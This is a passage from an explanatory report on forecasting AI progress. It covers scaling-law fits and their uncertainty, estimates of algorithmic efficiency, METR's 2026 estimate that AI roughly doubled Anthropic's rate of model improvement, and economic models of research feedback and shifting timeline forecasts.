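Nobody knows *E* in advance, so researchers estimate all three constants together from the losses of small models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI did this shortly after GPT-4's training began, fitting the law to models trained by the same method with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The fitted law accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code.

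Nothing guarantees that the line continues, though. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, notes that the slope can vary with experimental conditions, and treats the law as a local pattern. Early scaling research shows that a good fit can still mislead. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss followed power laws over about eight orders of magnitude in compute. The largest models in the study had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. The results implied that ten times the compute should go to a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text.

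Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. They attributed the earlier result partly to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how much a model changes at each stage of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model, which made short training runs look less effective than they could have been. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) later reproduced the earlier law and attributed the difference to other details, including how the two teams counted parameters.

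Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule on a large model. One set of their experiments used at most 3 × 10²¹ operations, and they extrapolated the results to about 190 times as much compute, the amount used to train DeepMind's Gopher model. With that compute they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

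Kaplan and colleagues had noticed a contradiction in their own equations. Under their recipe, training text grew so slowly that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss possible with so little text. They estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there. The largest known training run has now used nearly 600 times that many operations. Under the corrected rule, text grows fast enough to avoid the contradiction, so the apparent limit came from the original recipe.

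*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) lists exponents of 0.057 for the Kaplan law and 0.155 to 0.178 for the Chinchilla law. The Kaplan law has no irreducible-loss term *E* and leaves out part of the compute, so a forecaster can't combine the exponent from one study with the formula from the other.

### How precise the extrapolations are

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) found that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported implausibly narrow confidence intervals, and they accepted the point. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data from the published chart and calculated that the interval for the exponent that links compute to the best model size should be more than forty times wider. The central estimate remained 0.5. The wider interval matters little for choosing a model's size, because even an error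 as large as the whole corrected interval, 0.045, changes the recommended size by only 23% over a hundredfold increase in compute.

Errors in predicted loss can matter much more. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's curve. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. If compute grows fourfold each year, developers would reach that loss 1.9 to 3.6 years later on the most pessimistic curve than on the most optimistic one.

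These are extremes, so a typical error should be smaller. Part of the spread arose because the standard method missed the best fit. But better fitting doesn't remove the problem. On synthetic data, two curves each within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold.

Poor tuning can hide a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they could not find a usable law. With 256 they got an accurate one. Larger models were less sensitive to their settings. An outside researcher with enough compute for only a few runs could report a break in scaling that more tuning would have removed.

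### Converting compute into years

Researchers test a scaling law over a range of compute, and forecasters need a span of time. If a forecast goes *R* times beyond the largest run in the data, and compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the frontier covers that distance in

years = log *R* / log *g*

| Compute growth per year | 100 times beyond the data | 300 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
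| 5-fold | 2.9 years | 3.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 4-fold | 3.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 5.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 8.2 years | 13.3 years |

Suppose a scaling law can be trusted up to 100 times the largest amount of compute in its data. If compute grows fourfold a year, about the average that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives for the past decade, training runs will reach that limit in 3.3 years. If compute doubles each year, they will take 6.6 years. Slower scaling therefore lengthens the period over which the law can be trusted, but also means less progress each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that if the recent fivefold annual growth continued until 2030, training runs would use roughly 3,000 times today's compute. If compute doubled each year instead, the same increase would take more than 11 years.

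The extra years help only if developers keep training models in much the same way. OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4 spanned an increase in compute that would take 6.6 years at fourfold annual growth, but it was for a run already under way, and the training method stayed the same throughout. Over 6.6 years, developers would replace much of their data and many of their algorithms, and the trend in OpenAI's own loss results has already broken once.

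When a forecaster measures progress in effective compute, better algorithms also shorten the time it takes to cover the range. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and covers a hundredfold range in 1.9 years.

### From loss to abilities

Most readers of AI forecasts want to know what models will be able to do, and they can't learn that from a predicted loss. One approach is to relate compute directly to benchmark results. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) describes earlier work by Owen, who fitted curves of this kind to pooled data on public models from different developers. Pooling provides more data, but some developers get much more capability than others from the same compute.

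Ruan and colleagues tried to separate the two. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families and reduced them to a few underlying dimensions of capability. One dimension accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and three for about 97%. Within each family, the main dimension rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. They then fitted S-shaped curves that linked these dimensions to harder tasks. Curves fitted only to models weaker than Llama 2 7B could predict several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in larger models, and curves fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5 accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent.

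However, the prediction for GPT-4 relied on GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks. Forecasting an agent's performance two years ahead would first require forecasting those scores. Ruan and colleagues registered their fitted curves in advance to check them against later models, which is a fairer test of how far ahead the curves can predict.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, were less optimistic. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance changed with loss in a simple, regular way on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped, varied erratically, or showed no trend. The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one study found smooth improvement, while another, which used fewer answer choices and a somewhat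 different set-up, found ups and downs.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if a simple transformation of the loss gave a straight line, so they classed sudden S-shaped gains as irregular. Ruan and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves. Such curves could make some of the 28 tasks predictable, but not the ones with no trend. The steep part of an S-curve is also hard to locate before performance has begun to rise.

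Loss predicts a model's abilities better when the training data stays the same. The 2026 study by Lourie and colleagues relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to equal loss have equal abilities, even if they differ in size and architecture. Because frontier developers keep changing their data, a curve that predicts ability from loss may work well for a company's next model but fail for an outsider who extends it over several years.

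### Sudden abilities

On some tasks, models do no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and then they begin to succeed. Researchers call such abilities emergent. If important abilities usually arrive this way, forecasters will get little warning.

Some researchers argue that the jump comes from the way tests are scored, which can make steady improvement on each step of a task look like a leap on the whole task. If a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 1% of such tasks. At 90% it completes 12%, at 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Others attribute the jump to the small number of model sizes in most studies, which leaves gaps in the curve. Ruan and colleagues obtained smooth curves from many models, which supports this explanation.

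Giving a model more attempts can also reveal progress earlier. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each try will nearly always fail on a single try, but it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a thousand tries. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted a scaling law to success rates measured over different numbers of attempts. The law's constants changed with the number of attempts, which gives forecasters some control over how predictable the results are.

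Lourie and colleagues, however, point to abilities that still appeared suddenly under better metrics. Kaplan and colleagues had warned in 2020 that smooth gains in loss might hide qualitative changes in ability. The scoring argument seems right for many tasks. But a smooth curve found after a jump explains it too late to forecast it, so the argument extends how far ahead forecasts can be trusted only if someone chose a suitable measure beforehand.

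### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning and long reasoning at run time have a much shorter record than pretraining. Developers publish little about what they spend on these methods, and Epoch AI finds too few public figures to estimate a growth trend for compute used after pretraining. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. At fourfold annual growth, an increase of that size would take about 20 months, but the gain from reasoning models came all at once. The estimate is of little help in predicting how much another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would add.

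Early growth in the compute used for reinforcement learning is also a poor guide to later growth. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 5% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold. After two and a half years it would take half the total, and its growth would soon have to slow to roughly the growth rate of the total. A forecaster who extended the early rate would predict too much progress, even if the return on each unit of compute had stayed the same.

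Models trained with similar amounts of compute can perform very differently once developers have refined them. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates the best performance developers can reach at each level of pretraining compute, rather than the average, and checks whether that limit changes over time. These estimates suit forecasts of what will be possible, but a developer that finds a better refinement method can still move the limit.

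Epoch AI's data on hard problems from the MATH benchmark show that accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens a model writes when reasoning at run time. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore requires multiplying the number of tokens by the same factor. The conversion into years fails here because a company can use a hundred times more compute on one problem tomorrow without building a data centre. AI can therefore first achieve something well before the date projected from a trend in ordinary use.

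Falling prices then bring such results into ordinary use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a result that costs a hundred times too much for everyday use becomes affordable in two to three years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, at which the same result would take between eight months and two years. Expensive demonstrations are therefore among the better early signs of what AI will do routinely, though they may precede routine use by less than a year.

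### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers can estimate how much compute better algorithms save from historical records or from experiments that compare methods directly.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted a scaling law to 231 models published from 2012 to 2023, assuming that each model's effective size and the effective size of its dataset grew exponentially with its publication date. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the central estimate, algorithmic efficiency rose about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. The transformer, the architecture behind most language models since 2017, accounted for a 7.2-fold gain, about a fifth of the algorithmic total on a logarithmic scale. The researchers did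 not observe the 22,000-fold gain directly, and they cautioned that some gains might depend on scale.

Gundlach and colleagues tested that possibility in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move to the transformer from the older LSTM design, reduced it 7.9-fold. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, so an estimate built from even a careful list of improvements can overstate their combined effect.

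Comparing how the transformer and the LSTM scaled revealed much larger gains. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023 training runs, its advantage was 352-fold. Switching from Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's multiplied the gain by another 3.7. Together, these two changes accounted for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

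Much of the apparently steady progress may therefore have come from using a few old innovations at larger scale, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of modern models relative to the LSTM grows 63% a year when compute grows 4.1-fold a year. Relative to an ordinary transformer, it stays at twofold. If compute only doubled each year, the same relationship would give 27% annual growth relative to the LSTM, even if researchers were just as inventive.

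The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Epoch AI objects that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so conclusions about frontier models require extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000. The experiments' total is also 6.5 times smaller than the historical estimate and leaves out gains from better data. However, the historical estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, and Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the rate of progress look up to nine times too fast.

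### Estimates from 2026

Recent work attributes much of the gain to data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and text collections from successive years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Measured together, the two reduced it 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han warn that the most valuable changes to recipes may be those that make very large runs possible, which small experiments can't detect. Careful data selection may also matter less for large models.

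Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the minimum compute falls for matching an existing level of capability. Developers who are catching up can learn from the outputs of stronger models, which the first developers to reach that level can't do.

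| Source | What it measures | Saving per year | Time to save 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Data and recipes, small models | 1.57-fold | 10 years |
| Gundlach | Algorithms, with data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold | 10 years |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Main innovations, extended to frontier scale | 2.1-fold | 6 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 4.6 years |
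| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10-fold | 2 years |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

These figures measure different things, so they shouldn't be averaged. A rate near the bottom of the table suits a forecast of when a second company will match today's best model, but not a forecast of the frontier. Biological Anchors went wrong through this kind of error, because it took a rate from the wrong sort of task. Even estimates that agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that all imply a halving time of six to eight months, but one concerns pretraining and another the cost of running models, and a change that makes a model cheaper to run needn't make it cheaper to train.

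Developers also differ in how much compute they need to reach the same capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that this amount varied by up to 61-fold between developers. Progress shared by all developers had reduced it 7.5-fold, while compute at the frontier had grown nearly 5,000-fold. A change in the leading company could therefore look like a burst of algorithmic progress.

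### Steady small gains and rare large ones

The size of individual gains affects the horizon even when the average rate is the same. Suppose efficiency improves tenfold every two years on average. If the improvement comes from many independent gains of 5% each, arriving at random, about 47 will arrive in two years. Good and bad luck largely cancel, and efficiency will improve between about 6.5-fold and 15-fold four times out of five.

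If progress instead comes from single tenfold breakthroughs that arrive at random, once every two years on average, there is a 37% chance that none arrives in the next two years, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more, which would be at least a hundredfold improvement. A forecaster who knew the average rate and predicted one breakthrough would be off by at least a factor of ten 63% of the time. Over ten years the random variation partly averages out, so rare breakthroughs cause larger errors in short forecasts than in long ones, relative to the progress expected.

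The findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that algorithmic progress is a mixture of rare breakthroughs and gradual gains. The transformer was one such breakthrough, and its advantage then grew smoothly for years as developers scaled up. Progress between breakthroughs may be quite predictable as long as compute growth is. The next breakthrough may be hard to spot, because a method whose advantage grows with scale can look no better than existing methods, or even worse, in small experiments. AI systems that search for better algorithms could also change how often breakthroughs come.

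Forecasts are more sensitive to a compute slowdown if algorithmic gains depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them, so capability stagnates if compute stops growing. For a milder case, suppose efficiency improves 2.7-fold a year and compute grows fourfold, until compute growth falls to twofold. If algorithms improve independently of compute, effective compute still grows 5.4-fold a year. If all the measured gains come from scaling up existing methods, efficiency growth drops to 1.6-fold and effective compute grows only 3.3-fold. After five years the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 12, although both fit the data from before the slowdown equally well.

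## Evidence that AI speeds up AI research, and models of the feedback

If AI speeds up AI research, the growth rate that forecasters extrapolate depends on how capable AI already is. This feedback happens inside AI companies, and until 2026 outsiders had little evidence of its size. In November 2026 METR published an estimate for one company. Economists have also worked out how strong the feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating.

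### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

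The 95% interval applies to one way of analysing the scores. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It offered two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

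The result also depends on the date chosen for the break. In spring 2026, Anthropic calculated that if the break came with Claude Opus 4.5, growth in its scores rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a 1.9-fold increase. If the break came one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a 4.3-fold increase. The higher estimate is based on only about two months of progress after the break.

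METR could see unreleased models, which gave it an advantage over outside forecasters. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae reports that METR's was higher because it included newer models. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, a common name for research feedback.) Outsiders will therefore usually detect such a break some months after the company could have.

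Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed about the result.

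Even a company with all the data can struggle to measure its own growth rate. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

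### Explaining the speed-up

Anthropic's training compute was growing throughout, but steady growth in compute produces steady progress, so compute could have caused the speedup only by growing faster than before. METR examined the company's training compute in several areas and was confident that this was not the cause.

A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a single research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that none of them can explain why it lasted. The acceleration had lasted only a year, which weakens this argument. According to gw, two years of accumulated research improved OpenAI's pretraining all at once, and a backlog like that could take a year or more to use up. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. For October 2026, it guessed that about 80% of the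 acceleration came from the use of AI, but called this figure very uncertain.

If compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling overall progress requires algorithmic progress to more than double. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that compute contributed 0.27 units of capability a year and better algorithms 0.30, for a total of 0.57. If the same split applied to Anthropic and compute's contribution stayed at 0.27, doubling the total to 1.14 would require algorithms to contribute 0.87, almost three times as much as before. If AI accounted for 80% of the extra 0.57, progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

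The main rival explanation is that Anthropic spent more on research, including compute for experiments, which isn't part of training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If AI doubles researchers' productivity, the company has a strong incentive to double the compute for their experiments too, because many of their ideas would otherwise go untested. Progress then doubles, but on a logarithmic scale only 55% of the gain comes from labour. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI, and Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

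The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also argue that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, adds another input, the compute that AI systems use to write software, design experiments and produce training data. All the leading companies have increased this compute enormously since METR's baseline period.

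But research compute is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Under Greenblatt's formula, nearly tripling software progress with compute alone would take about 11 times as much research compute as the earlier trend would have supplied (2.9^(1/0.45)). If labour and compute rose by the same factor, each would need to be only 2.9 times as high.

Tadepalli and METR may also disagree more about how to assign credit than about what happened. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, the gain depended on both the compute and the AI. Forecasters should still estimate the two contributions separately, because the company can only keep expanding its research compute while it can get more money and chips. The part of the acceleration that depends on compute could fade around 2028 or 2029, when growth in the leading companies' compute may slow. A gain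 from better AI researchers would be less exposed to that slowdown.

### Surveys, code and a public contest

Anthropic's staff describe a much larger effect than METR measured. In informal polls in October 2026, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure from a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and faster individual work doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company. People can also mistake a slowdown for a speedup. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers using much weaker models thought that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

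The polls and METR's estimate conflict less than they appear to. Under Greenblatt's formula, 12 times as much labour with the same compute raises software progress 3.9-fold (12^0.55), which is not far above the near-tripling that a doubling of total progress implies. This agreement doesn't strongly support either figure, because the exponent of 0.55 is one modeller's assumption. Greenblatt was sceptical of an earlier staff survey that gave a fourfold gain. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked Anthropic to state its institutional view and ideally to let outsiders run the surveys.

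Counting code avoids relying on impressions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had therefore made individual researchers more than twice as productive, though some METR colleagues disagree. As a simple illustration, eight times the code would double research output if output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, or increase it 2.8-fold if output rises with the square root.

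One objection is that the extra code may be worth less, because developers now write code to test ideas they would previously have dropped. Another is that coding was never the bottleneck. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding, and nothing can speed up or replace the other half. Even if coding became instant, they could only double their output, and they would have no use for more than twice the code. The amount of code rose eightfold, so either the bottleneck is less strict than this or most of the extra code adds little, and the amount of code alone isn't enough to tell which.

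Public contests are easier to check. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on the same hardware. They cut the record from 45 minutes in mid-2024 to under three minutes about a year later. In April 2026 METR classified the contributions by whether people or AI agents made them. A falling record alone is not evidence of research feedback, because the record was already falling fast when people did nearly all the work. Faster improvement as the agents' share grew would be evidence of feedback.

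Even then, AI would probably help less with frontier research than with the contest. Each contest experiment takes minutes and a computer grades the result, so an agent can try many ideas. A frontier training run takes months, and its developers have to judge from small experiments what will work at full scale.

### How the feedback works

The equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithmic progress can include research labour as well as compute:

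growth rate of *A* = *K* · *L*^*a* · *E*^λ / *A*^β

*L* is research labour by people and AI, *a* measures how much adding labour helps, and *K* is a constant. As before, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *E* is compute for experiments, and β reflects how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

To add feedback, suppose that research labour grows with efficiency as *A*^φ, because better algorithms yield more and better AI researchers. If efficiency rises by 1%, labour rises by φ% and the flow of research by *aφ*%. Meanwhile, the harder search for ideas reduces the growth rate by β%. The strength of the feedback is the ratio of the two:

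*x* = *aφ*/β

This kind of exponent is called an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists, concludes from more detailed models that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop. The simple version here has three cases.

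- **If *x* is below 1,** each improvement leads to a smaller one. With constant human staff and compute, the growth rate falls over time. If compute keeps growing steadily, efficiency settles at a constant growth rate, which is 1/(1 − *x*) times what it would have been without feedback.
- **If *x* is exactly 1,** the gain in research output just offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Efficiency keeps growing at a constant rate even without more staff or compute, and it speeds up if compute also grows.
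- **If *x* is above 1,** growth speeds up without any additional staff or compute, until something else limits it.

AI can therefore make a company progress much faster while the company is still far from runaway growth. At *x* = 0.5, feedback eventually doubles the growth rate of efficiency, and at *x* = 0.67 it triples it. Feedback this strong would be enough to explain a speed-up as large as the one METR found. METR's assessment is therefore consistent with the rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, published two months earlier, that feedback is getting stronger but can't yet sustain an acceleration by itself.

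The multiplier becomes very sensitive to *x* as *x* approaches 1. It doubles from 5 at *x* = 0.8 to 10 at *x* = 0.9, and nobody knows *x* to the nearest tenth. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham describe their calibration as very loose and a first draft. They consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop.

*x* can also change as AI improves. It could rise as AI takes over more research tasks, or fall if AI got better at research benchmarks without getting better at research, or if researchers ran short of data or compute. If it fell, an acceleration could begin and then die down. Whitfill and Cunningham reviewed these limits and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

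METR looked for the same limits at Anthropic and saw no sign that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, its view of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its conclusion.

### Small differences, large shifts in dates

The dates are sensitive to the same exponents. If a company's human staff and research compute stay constant, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *A*^*s*, where *s* = *aφ* − β. As efficiency rises, growth speeds up if *s* is positive and slows if it is negative. The table shows how long a thousandfold gain in efficiency would take if efficiency is now rising threefold a year.

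| *s* | Growth rate after a thousandfold gain, compared with today | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | One quarter | 13.6 years |
| −0.1 | Half | 9.1 years |
| 0 | The same | 6.3 years |
| 0.1 | Double | 4.5 years |
| 0.2 | Fourfold | 3.4 years |

Raising *s* from −0.1 to 0.1 halves the wait, bringing the date forward by more than four years. Yet over the first year, while efficiency triples, the growth rate would rise by only about 12% if *s* is 0.1 and fall by about 10% if *s* is −0.1. METR had unusual access to data, and its interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate. A measurement with that precision could not distinguish the two cases within a year.

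More data will help only slowly, because the difference between the cases grows only as efficiency improves. Experiments could help sooner. For example, a company could give some research teams much more AI labour and others much more compute, keep each team's other input the same, and compare how much each group improved its algorithms. Whitfill and Cunningham have published a list of measurements that AI companies could share.

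### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, includes research feedback in its forecasts and has revised them several times. The revisions cover more than one milestone, so the table lists each one separately.

| Published | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI that codes as well as the best human engineers, but faster and more cheaply | March 2027 in the scenario |
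| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 (all the authors) |

The date in the first row comes from a scenario its authors considered faster than the most likely course, and the middle rows are median forecasts. The last row concerns a harder milestone than coding and assumes nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. In the same November update, the authors gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

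Much of the movement in the forecast dates came from changes in how much the group thought AI would speed up research. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three years later than the April 2025 model had, mainly because the group assumed a smaller speedup before that point. By November 2026 the group had an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, which was its main reason for moving the dates earlier. Before then, even the author with the earliest dates had given only a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace the best researchers before 2029.

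By Nordhaus's test, the changes of direction are a good sign, because a reader could not have predicted the next revision from the last. But the revisions are large. Within 12 months, the forecast date for full automation of coding moved about three years later and then about a year and a half earlier. The squares of those two moves add up to about 11, which implies that the original date should have had a standard deviation of at least 3.4 years. This estimate is rough, because the rule strictly applies to mean dates and the first move compares two models, not one person's successive forecasts. Still, any single date from this series could be wrong by several years in either direction.

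The forecasters published their assumptions, so others can see why the dates changed. The record doesn't show that they were careless. A less informed forecaster who never explains a date can seem more certain by leaving it unchanged for years.

### Simpler models and their critics

In February 2026 Kwa published a simpler, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Project's model. According to METR, it forecast that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Kwa chose conservative assumptions and left out the possibility that AI develops far better judgement than people about which experiments to run.

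Models like this often represent automation with one number, the share *f* of research work that AI can do. If AI does that share at little cost, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies effective research labour by 1/(1 − *f*). Automating half the work doubles it, 90% multiplies it by 10, and 99% multiplies it by 100. The last few tasks matter most, so forecasts of 90% and 99% automation imply very different amounts of effective research labour. If *f* follows an S-shaped curve, going from 90% to 99% takes slightly longer than going from 50% to 90%.

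A model with fewer parameters is easier to check, because readers can see which assumption produces the result, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. Eight parameters are still a lot to estimate from a few years of data, and leaving out a mechanism means assuming it has no effect. Kwa's date of 2032 also came before METR's evidence from Anthropic and is for a different milestone from the full automation of coding, so the gap between it and the AI Futures Project's dates doesn't directly measure how much the forecasts disagree.

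The blogger titotal, in a June 2025 critique of the models behind *AI 2027*, raised a more basic objection to one version's assumption that each doubling of the task time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. Under this assumption, the total time for any number of doublings can't exceed ten times the length of the first. If the first takes 4.2 months, ten doublings take 27 months, 20 take 37, and infinitely many take 42. If every doubling took 4.2 months, ten would take 42 months and 20 would take 84. The forecast date therefore depends largely on the assumed curve and little on evidence about how far AI still has to go.

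This objection applies to any model that assumes the trend itself accelerates. Models that derive acceleration from automation are less open to it, because researchers can test whether AI is doing more of the research and whether that is making research faster. But these models need an estimate of the speedup, and the AI Futures Project's revisions show how much the forecasts depend on it.

### A long wait or a short one

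Ege Erdil has been a leading advocate of longer AI timelines. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, Patel interviewed Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had both worked on AI forecasts at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. At the time, they expected AGI in 2045 or later and did not find an intelligence explosion plausible. In a debate in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

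Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion with calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Machines became far more powerful, but farming, transport, law and finance also had to change, and each of these changes made the others more useful. Similarly, many automated AI researchers may have limited use without enough compute for experiments, new data and contact with the problems AI is supposed to solve. If these inputs can't replace one another, the scarcest one limits how fast AI improves.

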